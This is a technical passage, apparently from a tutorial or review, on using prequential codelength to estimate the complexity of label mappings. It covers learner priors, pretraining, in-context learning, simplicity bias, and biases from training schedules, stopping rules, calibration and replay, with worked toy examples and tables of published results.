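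The learner that stores words needs about 60 bits on the word-by-word mapping, using the earlier probabilities of 0.93 for a stored value and 0.01 for each of the others. On the sum mapping, the shapes still take about 30 bits. But each first word appears with eight different colours, so the stored colour is wrong every time the word returns, and the colours take 8 × 3 + 56 × 6.64, or about 396 bits. The total is about 426 bits. If the learner gave the other values zero probability, the total would be infinite, as it was for the random mapping.

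Suppose a second learner, before storing anything, subtracts the second word's number from the first word's and uses the result in place of the first word. For this learner, the sum mapping looks like a word-by-word mapping, and the word-by-word mapping looks like a sum.

| Learner | Word-by-word mapping (bits) | Sum mapping (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stores words | 60 | 426 |
| Subtracts, then stores words | 426 | 60 |
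| Equal mixture of the two | at most 61 | at most 61 |

With either of the first two learners, one mapping takes seven times as many bits to encode as the other, and more than the 384 bits of the uniform code. The mixture shows that both mappings have short descriptions.

No learner can avoid favoring some hypotheses over others. By the Kraft inequality, a learner can encode at most 2⁶⁰ of the 2³⁸⁴ possible lists of objects in 60 bits or fewer. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes a shared architecture as an implicit prior, because it gives short codes to some hypotheses and long codes to others.

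*From Entropy to Epiplexity* lists its fixed architecture and training method among its sources of error, but considers them unlikely to change which of two datasets ranks higher when the gap between their estimates is large. This is plausible if the learner suits both datasets about equally well. A large gap does not guarantee that it does, because the gap may itself come from the architecture, as the toy example shows.

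### Bits that pretraining moves into the learner

Pretraining shortens a codelength by moving bits into K(learner), a term that published results rarely include. Omitting this term leaves out only a short script for a network trained from scratch, but for a pretrained network it leaves out the weights or everything needed to reproduce them, including the pretraining data.

The omission is harmless if the question is how much a given model still has to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explicitly defines the codelength relative to the starting weights and the training algorithm. This codelength bounds K(y|x, learner), which may be far below K(y|x).

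The omission matters when someone compares different learners or makes a claim about the mapping itself. Elmoznino and colleagues criticize earlier claims that learned sequence models compress data better than gzip or JPEG, because those comparisons left out the model's size. Later studies that counted the weights reached more cautious conclusions. A fair comparison would count both the size of the model's weights and the size of gzip's decompression routine.

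Using the same pretrained learner for two mappings does not always solve the problem. Suppose a learner starts with the full table for one random mapping of the toy language and gives equal weight to that table and to the rule that stores words. The random mapping then takes 1 bit to encode, and the word-by-word mapping takes 49. K(learner) includes the table of about 296 bits in both bounds, so the table's length cancels when we subtract them. The random mapping still appears simpler because the table helps encode only that mapping.

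The same bias can be harder to notice with real data. If a language model was pretrained on many texts in one language and few in another, or on the test labels for one task, its codelengths partly reflect its pretraining data. Comparing codelengths between two tasks is reasonable only if pretraining helps equally with both. Repeating the measurement with a randomly initialized network of the same architecture can show how much of the difference in codelength depends on pretraining.

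If one learner serves many datasets, its description needs to be sent only once. For M datasets,

K(all the labels, given all the inputs) ≤ total of the M codelengths + K(learner) + constant.

Each dataset's share of K(learner) shrinks as the number of datasets, M, grows. This is also why training a learner on many datasets differs from hiding a single dataset's labels inside the learner.

### Learners trained to give short codes

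In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino and colleagues show that sequence models, such as Transformers, already acquire their prior knowledge by training to minimize prequential codelength. These models predict each item in a series from the items before it. If the items are the examples of a dataset, the summed prediction loss is the prequential codelength.

The model's weights stay fixed while it reads the dataset, so what it learns is stored in its activations. This is called in-context learning. Training the weights on many datasets minimizes the average codelength, which should produce a model that learns new mappings of the same kind quickly.

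They tested the idea on three kinds of small prediction task:

- noisy linear functions of three numbers,
- sums of three sine waves, with frequencies that all the datasets share and amplitudes that vary,
- a version of the game Mastermind, with a secret code of eight digits and six possible values per digit.

In Mastermind, each input is a random guess. Its two labels are the number of correct digits in the right place and the number of correct digits in any place. The researchers trained the Transformer on 10,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each and tested it on 100 new datasets.

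A control model had the same architecture but was trained to predict labels it had already read instead of unseen ones. Both models had to summarize the earlier examples in 128 numbers before making a prediction, which kept the control from copying the labels. The model trained on unseen labels predicted new labels better after few examples on all three tasks, with a larger advantage on the harder ones, but the two did equally well after many examples. In a separate test with 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the control fitted unnecessary high-degree terms, while the other model found simpler curves.

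The researchers also compared the Transformer with ordinary training, in which a new fully connected network starts from random weights for every dataset. The Transformer did better on small datasets in all three tasks. With more data, ordinary training caught up, and on Mastermind it overtook the Transformer. They attribute this to underfitting by the Transformer, which has to learn a dataset in one pass through its layers, whereas gradient descent can keep adjusting a network's weights for as long as necessary.

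The Transformer had already been trained on ten million examples from related datasets, so this comparison doesn't show that one learner gives a shorter complete description. The Transformer could learn the three shared frequencies during that training, while a model trained the ordinary way had to learn them again for each dataset. The paper's inequality for the trained learner therefore bounds the complexity of each dataset given that learner.

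In Mastermind, building the rules into the learner can shorten the code for the labels by thousands of bits. There are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible secrets. A learner that knows the rules and starts with all secrets equally likely needs at most 21 bits to encode the labels for any number of guesses. A uniform code over the nine possible values of each of the two labels takes about 6,340 bits for 1,000 guesses.

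Judging from the layer sizes, the Transformer has at least two million weights. At 32 bits each and spread over the 10,000 training datasets, they would add about 6,700 bits per dataset, which is more than the uniform code takes. A program that generates the artificial games and repeats the training would describe the weights in far fewer bits. But that program would have to contain the rules of Mastermind, so the rules would still be part of K(learner).

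The best architecture depended on the task. On Mastermind, only a Transformer without the 128-number summary did well. On artificial sequences that imitate some statistical properties of language, that Transformer did worse than two versions of Mamba, an architecture that updates a running summary as it reads. All the networks had the same training objective, so the objective alone did not ensure a short code.

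Broad pretraining doesn't guarantee a tight estimate. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rules of Mastermind and a growing list of examples. Its codelength was longer than that of a small network trained on the game, and even longer than that of a baseline that predicted labels from their frequencies so far. The result concerns one older model, but it shows that prequential coding can greatly overestimate the complexity of an unfamiliar mapping even when the model has extensive prior knowledge.

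### Which mapping a network settles on

Codelengths that depend on the learner are still useful for predicting what that learner will do. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses them to predict which of several available patterns a network will rely on as its training set grows. For N labels, the total description length of a candidate model p is

total = L(p) + N × (average bits per label under p).

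L(p) is the number of bits for the model, estimated as before from the area above the final loss. With little data, a simple model has the smaller total even if it predicts poorly. With more data, a better predictor makes up for its longer description. The two totals are equal at

N = (difference in model bits) / (difference in bits per label).

The paper tests this on small images of handwritten digits, where the task is to decide whether the digit is at least 5. In the first experiment, the digit's colour also predicts the label 75% of the time. A model that uses colour needs 0.81 bits per label, while a model that reads the digit perfectly needs none. If the digit-reading model took 580 more bits to describe than the colour model, the predicted switch from colour to shape would come after about 715 labels.

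In the second experiment, colour alone does not predict the label because its meaning differs between two equally common groups of images. The digit predicts the label 85% of the time. A column of pixels at the edge of each image shows one of 50 random patterns specific to its group, so a network that memorizes all 100 patterns can identify the group and combine it with the colour to predict the label exactly. The theory predicts that a network will use the digit at first and switch to the patterns when it has enough data.

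To estimate each L(p), the researchers trained networks on versions of the data in which only one kind of feature remained informative. They then trained new networks on the original images, with training sets of many sizes. To see what a network relied on, they shuffled one feature among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

The networks switched from colour to shape in the first experiment and from shape to the edge patterns in the second. Across repeated tests with different amounts of noise and between 1 and 100 patterns per group, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts because they could use part of one feature while they learned another.

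In the first experiment, more data made the classifier more reliable because it switched away from colour, which might not predict the label elsewhere. In the second, more data made the network switch from the digit to patterns that would be useless in a new group of images. At dataset sizes between these two kinds of switch, the network uses the intended feature.

The test used only one kind of small network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, for both the predictions and the observations. It is good evidence that learning curves on separate features predict which feature a network will use, but it doesn't show that the network learned the mapping with the lower Kolmogorov complexity.

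A different learner might well make the opposite choice in the second experiment. Suppose it already knows that the edge pattern determines what the colour means, and it stores each pattern when it first appears. It then needs one bit for each of the 100 patterns, or about 100 bits in total. The shortest published prequential code for the ten-class MNIST labels takes about 3,000 bits. The edge column is therefore probably simpler than the digit for this learner, although the paper treats the edge column as the complex feature.

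Pretraining could also move the switch points. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* suggests that a pretrained network already contains some of the bits needed for a complex model, so it could switch to that model with less data. The paper's experiments used only randomly initialized networks, so they did not test this.

### What makes a comparison fair

For two mappings and one learner, subtracting the two codelengths gives

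L₁ − L₂ = (K₁ − K₂) − (I₁ − I₂) + (S₁ − S₂).

The difference in codelength equals the difference in complexity if the learner has the same amount of prior knowledge about both mappings and wastes the same number of bits on both. Using the same learner for both mappings guarantees neither condition.

Training from scratch keeps prior knowledge small. If pretraining is unavoidable, the researcher should check whether the pretraining data contain the labels or favor one mapping. Slack is harder to check because K(y|x) is unknown for real data, but the researcher can test the learner on artificial mappings that resemble the real ones and have known short programs. If the learner needs thousands of bits to encode a mapping that a hundred-bit program can compute, its long codelength for a similar real mapping is weak evidence of complexity.

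Several model classes give better evidence than one. The researcher can run the same J learners on both mappings and take the shortest codelength for each, adding log₂ J bits to identify the learner that produced it. Both results are still upper bounds if K(learner) includes the list of learners. In the toy example, this gives 61 bits for each mapping and removes the false difference between them. Switching between learners during transmission, as Blier and Ollivier did, can shorten the codes further.

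When comparing two mappings, the search over architectures must be equally thorough for both. Trying fifty architectures on one mapping and only one on the other would favor the first, even after counting the bits needed to specify the chosen architecture. If the ranking changes from one reasonable model class to another, the codelengths don't determine which mapping is simpler.

Proving that one mapping is simpler than another requires an upper bound on the complexity of the first and a lower bound on the complexity of the second. Suppose the toy language had 256 words for each position and 256 values for each attribute, which makes 65,536 sentences. The word-by-word mapping then takes 512 × 8 = 4,096 bits, or about 20,000 with a two-kilobyte script for the learner. By the counting argument, a random shuffle of the objects almost certainly has no program much shorter than 954,000 bits. The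 word-by-word mapping is therefore simpler, however loose its upper bound is. Nobody has a comparable lower bound for two natural languages or two trained networks.

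## Bias from the optimizer, the stopping rule and the block schedule

Two researchers who train the same type of network on the same labels can get codelengths that differ by more than 25%. A poor choice of optimizer, stopping rule or block schedule usually biases the estimate upwards, because a badly trained model predicts the next labels worse than it could. The extra bits have nothing to do with the mapping. Apart from prior knowledge in the learner, the estimate can be too low only if training uses information that Bob doesn't have and Alice doesn't send.

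### Overconfidence on small samples

A label that the model gave a probability of 0.001 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to encode. Such mistakes probably explain much of the slow start on CIFAR-10 described earlier.

Suppose a network picks the right one of ten classes 60% of the time, but always gives its guess a probability of 0.991 and each other class 0.001. Its code length averages 4.0 bits per label, which is worse than the uniform code's 3.3. If it made the same guesses but gave each a probability of 0.6 and spread the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other classes, its accuracy would still be 60%, but the average would be 2.2 bits.

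Calibration corrects the probabilities without changing the guesses. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Multiplying all the scores by a number b between 0 and 1 brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. In the example, b = 0.38 turns 0.991 into 0.6.

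The learner has to choose b using labels that the network has not trained on, because an overfitted network predicts its own training labels almost perfectly. Bob must have those labels too. Bornschein and colleagues meet both conditions with a method they call forward calibration. Alice first encodes a new batch of labels with the current model. She and Bob then use the batch to adjust b by one gradient step before training the network's weights on it. This takes almost no extra computation, and the network still trains on every label. When Bornschein and colleagues instead retrain the network from scratch, they set aside a tenth of the labels for calibration and can't use them to train the weights.

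Label smoothing counters overconfidence during training by setting the target probability of the true class slightly below 1 and dividing the remainder among the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.01, which Bornschein and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the targets are 0.991 for the true class and 0.001 for each of the others, as in the example. If the network never becomes more confident than these targets, encoding a label takes at most about 10 bits.

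Stronger smoothing can lengthen the code once the network has learned the mapping. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses a strength of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, which makes the target for the true class 0.901. If the network always gives the true class exactly this probability, the code still takes 0.15 bits per label, or 7.5 kbits for 50,000 labels. Calibration can save some of these bits, since b may also be greater than 1.

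### Augmentation, regularization and tuning

Blier and Ollivier added data augmentation and batch normalization to their VGG network together, so it's unclear how much each one shortened the code. Bornschein and colleagues tested three other techniques separately, using a VGG network for the two CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) for ImageNet. One of them, weight standardization, rescales the weights of each convolutional filter to a common mean and spread. The table gives the resulting codelengths in kbits.

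| Added to the baseline | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 | 149 | 3,360 |
| Forward calibration | 45.9 | 145 | 3,270 |
| Label smoothing | 46.3 | 148 | 3,290 |
| Weight standardization | 38.1 | 134 | – |
| All of the above | 33.6 | 129 | 3,190 |

Together, the techniques shorten the CIFAR-10 code by 28% but the CIFAR-100 code by only 14%. The ratio of the CIFAR-100 code length to the CIFAR-10 code length therefore rises from 3.2 with baseline training to 3.8 with the improved training. This ratio depends on the training procedure even when both datasets use the same one.

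Calibration alone saves only 2 to 3%, probably because most labels are encoded after the worst overconfidence has passed. Calibration should matter more for small datasets, where the early labels make up a larger share of the total.

Data augmentation also introduces prior knowledge. Flipping training photographs from left to right while keeping their labels trains the network to give a photograph and its mirror image the same label. This helps with labels such as "car" and "horse", but if the task is to say which way a car is facing, the flipped photographs have false labels. Augmentation can therefore make one mapping look simpler and another look more complex. Researchers who compare mappings should either use only transformations that preserve the labels of both, or repeat the comparison without augmentation.

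Tuning the hyperparameters can affect the codelength more than a large change in architecture. On ImageNet, the best ResNet-50 from a random search had a codelength of 3,190 kbits, while a hand-tuned ResNet-50 had one of 2,780 kbits. ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, had a codelength of 2,840 kbits with the best settings from its random search. If someone tunes the learning rate carefully for one mapping and uses the default for another, the difference in codelength partly reflects the difference in tuning.

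The choice of optimizer seems to matter less. Bornschein and colleagues mostly used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and their control experiments with two other optimizers suggested similar results. Ordinary training usually lowers the learning rate as the end approaches, but a learner that keeps receiving new labels has no such end, so Bornschein and colleagues left out the decay. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* restarts the schedule for each block of its CIFAR-100 experiments, raising the rate over the first 5% of the steps and then lowering it almost to zero.

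### The block schedule

The toy language with 64 sentences shows how much retraining in blocks can lengthen the code. The learner that stores words needs 48 bits for the word-by-word mapping if it retrains after every sentence. If the first block holds 32 sentences, Alice needs 32 × 6 = 192 bits before the learner has learned anything.

The next table compares this mapping with the random one under the plain lookup learner. The figures for the word-by-word mapping are averages over random orders.

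| Sentences per block | Word-by-word mapping (bits) | Random mapping (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 384 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 58 | 384 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 73 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 107 | 384 | 3.6 |
| 32 | 193 | 384 | 2.0 |

Large blocks add nothing to the code length of the random mapping, because the lookup learner can't predict a new sentence however often it retrains. They add the most for mappings that a learner picks up quickly. Large blocks therefore make simple and complex mappings look more alike, even if the researcher uses the same schedule for both.

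The usual remedy is to make the first blocks small and the later ones larger, because the loss tends to fall fastest at the start. Elmoznino and colleagues give this reason for the growing blocks in their experiment with image captions. Blier and Ollivier double the training set with each block, while *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses up to 40 blocks, so its training set grows by only about 15% at a time.

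The size of the first block should be checked separately. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses a first block of 250 labels for CIFAR-100, which take about 1,660 bits under the uniform code. That is a small share of a code of around 100 kbits, but it would be too large a share in a study with only a few thousand labels.

The losses for each block also show how much the schedule could matter. In the earlier example with 1,600 labels, the blocks took 1,380 bits in total. If we instead calculate each block's code length using the next model's loss on new labels, where the next model is the one that has also trained on that block, the total is 1,070 bits. If the loss falls steadily as labels are added, the total for a learner that retrains after every label must lie between these two figures.

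The estimate for the model alone is more sensitive to the schedule. Subtracting the 800 bits needed to encode the labels with the final model leaves between 270 and 580 bits, so the block schedule could account for more than half of the 580-bit estimate. Halving the block sizes and repeating the measurement would narrow this range.

### Data order and random seeds

When blocks are large, the order of the data can change the total considerably, even with the same mapping and learner. In the word-by-word mapping with blocks of eight, if each of the first eight sentences uses new words in both positions, the first block introduces all 16 words and the total is 48 bits. If Alice instead sorts the sentences by their first word, each of the seven later blocks has a first word that Bob has never seen. Each of those blocks adds 8 × 3 = 24 bits, so the total is 216 bits.

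Shuffling the data makes an extreme order unlikely, and averaging over several shuffles reduces the remaining variation. The average codelength is a valid upper bound, apart from the bits needed to identify a run, because at least one run is no longer than the average. Reporting only the shortest run is also valid if the total includes the bits needed to identify it, as with hyperparameters.

The order of some data matters. Bornschein and colleagues also used about 37 million photographs sorted by date, with the place where each was taken as the label. The relation between images and places changed over time, and the code was shorter when the network trained more often on recent photographs. On their shuffled datasets, training almost equally often on old and new examples worked best. Shuffling the dated photographs would have removed the change over time, so the code length would have measured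 the complexity of a different mapping.

Random seeds can control the initial weights, the order of the data, dropout and augmentation. Repeating the measurement with several seeds shows how much the codelength depends on them. Elmoznino and colleagues report standard deviations over five seeds for the agents' languages and three for the natural languages. Three runs estimate the spread only roughly. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the measured value.

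Error bars over seeds don't include errors that are the same in every run. If the first block is too large, or if the network can't learn a certain pattern, every seed produces a codelength that is too long by a similar amount. The error bars may then be small even though the estimate is far from K(y|x). To see the effect of the block schedule or the learning rate, a researcher has to vary it as well as the seed.

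The error bars also depend on what each seed changes. If each seed trains new agents as well as a new learner, the error bars mix differences between languages with measurement noise. Training several learners on a single language would separate the two. When two mappings have the same inputs, the best comparison uses the same data orders and initial weights for both and reports the difference for each pair of runs, so much of the shared random variation cancels.

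### Stopping with labels that Bob doesn't have

Early stopping based on held-out labels that Bob doesn't have makes the code invalid. Elmoznino and colleagues stopped training this way in their study of the agents' languages, so their total is the length of a message that Bob could not decode. They held out 400 of the 3,200 pairs of sentences and objects. Each object occurs 50 times in the full set, so 400 random pairs will usually include all 64 objects. The held-out pairs thus contain nearly the whole mapping, even when Bob has received only one block.

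This leak is limited because the held-out labels affect the model only through when training stops. Alice can make the code valid by sending Bob the stopping point of each training run. There are 56 blocks of 50 pairs, and every block after the first needs a run, so she sends 55 stopping points. If each run can last up to 128 passes over the data, each stopping point takes 7 bits, or 385 bits in total. The limit of 128 is an assumption, but any similar limit gives a similar total.

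A correction of 385 bits is large for a study this small. It is about equal to the 384 bits that Elmoznino and colleagues count for the objects themselves, and more than the 300 bits that an ideal learner would need for a word-by-word language with these blocks. Adding the correction could halve such a language's score. The correction would be the same for both groups of languages, so it could not reverse their ranking by codelength, but it would bring their scores closer together.

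Sending the stopping points adds a negligible amount to the code length for larger datasets. The stopping points in Blier and Ollivier's self-switch code for CIFAR-10 take about 43 bits, roughly 0.1% of the total. That code also needs no held-out examples, because the sender chooses each stopping point using the block about to be sent.

For a small dataset, there are cheaper ways to make the code valid:

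- Alice and Bob can fix the number of passes in advance, which takes no bits beyond the description of the learner. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* does this, with 40 passes for the smallest training sets and 200 for the largest.
- Alice can choose one number of passes for the whole transmission and send it once, in 7 bits.
- Both can hold out some of the labels that Bob already has. This works poorly at the start, since a tenth of the first 50 pairs is only five.
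- Alice can send the held-out labels first and count them. In the study of the agents' languages, 400 objects would take 2,400 bits under the uniform code, so this is the worst option there.

A fixed number of passes can be too high for one mapping and too low for another. Trying two or three values on both mappings would show whether the comparison depends on the number of passes.

### Retraining from scratch, warm starts and replay

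Small blocks and repeated runs reduce the bias, but they require more training. With training sets that double in size, one pass over all of them takes less than twice as many examples as one pass over the largest. The finer schedule for CIFAR-100 in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* takes roughly six times as much training as a single run on the full dataset. Bornschein and colleagues compared four ways of spending a given amount of computation:

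- Training from scratch starts with new random weights for every block, as Blier and Ollivier did.
- Fine-tuning keeps the weights from the previous block and continues training on all the labels sent so far. This is also called a warm start.
- A replay buffer keeps earlier examples in memory. The network trains on each new batch as it arrives and on old examples from the buffer.
- Replay streams read the old examples from disk, so memory doesn't limit how many the network can revisit.

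A replay stream is a pointer that moves through the data in order. Each time the learner reaches a new example, every stream supplies one old example, then either moves forward by one place or, with probability 1/t at step t, jumps back to the beginning. If the pointer was equally likely to be at any of the first t − 1 places, it is now equally likely to be at any of the first t, because (1 − 1/t) × 1/(t − 1) = 1/t. The network therefore revisits all earlier examples about equally often without fetching them from random places on the disk.

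Replay almost removes the bias that large blocks cause, because the model is updated after every batch of 32 to 512 examples. Limiting the size of the replay buffer lengthened the code noticeably. Keeping a random selection of old examples gave a longer code than keeping the most recent ones, perhaps because the network then trained on some examples only once. Using too many replay streams also lengthened the code on ImageNet.

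The main comparison covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and EMNIST (handwritten characters), with computing budgets that differed by a factor of about 100. Replay with unlimited access to old examples gave the shortest codes except on CIFAR-100 with the largest budgets, where training from scratch gave shorter ones.

The likely reason is the warm-start problem, which Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams described in 2020. A network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it often predicts new examples worse than one trained on everything from the start. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuned networks predicted about as well as the replay networks right after each round of training, while networks trained from scratch predicted better than both. Ash and Adams found that shrinking the weights and adding noise before continuing training can help. Bornschein and colleagues know of no technique that reliably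 solves the problem.

The next table shows their results with replay streams, alongside the test error of the same networks after ordinary training on the full dataset.

| Labels | Network | Codelength (kbits) | Test error, replay | Test error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Eight-layer convolutional | 3.0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 31.9 | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual | 33.0 | 7.4% | 6.7% |
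| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 135 | 32.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual | 126 | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3,190 | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 2,840 | 28.2% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet | Small Transformer | 3,940 | 31.7% | 28.1% |

Replay leaves a higher test error in most rows, which suggests that the last part of the code is longer than necessary. The warm-start problem may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers chose the replay settings to shorten the codelength rather than to lower the test error. Replay takes little compute, however. For the VGG network on CIFAR-10, measuring the codelength took about 6 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, compared with 8 × 10¹⁵ for the best ordinary training run.

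Training from scratch and replay therefore have different biases. With training from scratch, the model becomes outdated within each block, whereas replay may never reach the best predictions for the amount of data seen. With a small network and a few thousand labels, training from scratch with small blocks is feasible and avoids the warm-start problem. For a dataset like ImageNet, replay is the practical choice, and training one network from scratch on the full dataset shows how much replay raises the final loss.

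*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* returned to blocks in 2026, with warm starts between them. Its networks train on all earlier labels many times for each block, so the warm starts carry the model forward but save little computation. Each CIFAR-100 network typically took 8 to 16 hours on one A100 GPU. Warm starts can lengthen L_preq even when the final model fits its training labels equally well, so if they hurt some architectures more than others, they will distort comparisons of prequential regret between networks.

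### What to report with a codelength

Someone who wants to reproduce a codelength needs enough information to write Bob's program. A report should state:

- the dataset, the number of labels that the total covers, any labels held out, and the codelength of the same labels under the uniform code,
- the unit, and for real-valued outputs the step to which the researcher rounded them,
- the architecture and initial weights, including any pretraining,
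- the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, augmentation, regularization and calibration,
- the code for the first block and the full list of dataset sizes at which the model retrains,
- whether each training run starts from scratch, from the previous weights or with replay,
- the stopping rule, the labels it uses, and the bits for any stopping points that Alice sends,
- the number of hyperparameter settings tried for each mapping and the bits for naming the chosen one,
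- the number of runs, what differed between them, and whether the result is their average or their minimum.

Bornschein and colleagues' codelength for CIFAR-10 is 22,100 nats, or 31.9 kbits, compared with Blier and Ollivier's 45.3 kbits. Without the conversion from nats to bits, the first figure looks like less than half of the second.

If a paper reported the number of bits for each block and the final model's loss on both training labels and new ones, readers could recompute the total for a smaller dataset, see how much the first block contributes, and estimate how far a finer schedule might shorten the code.
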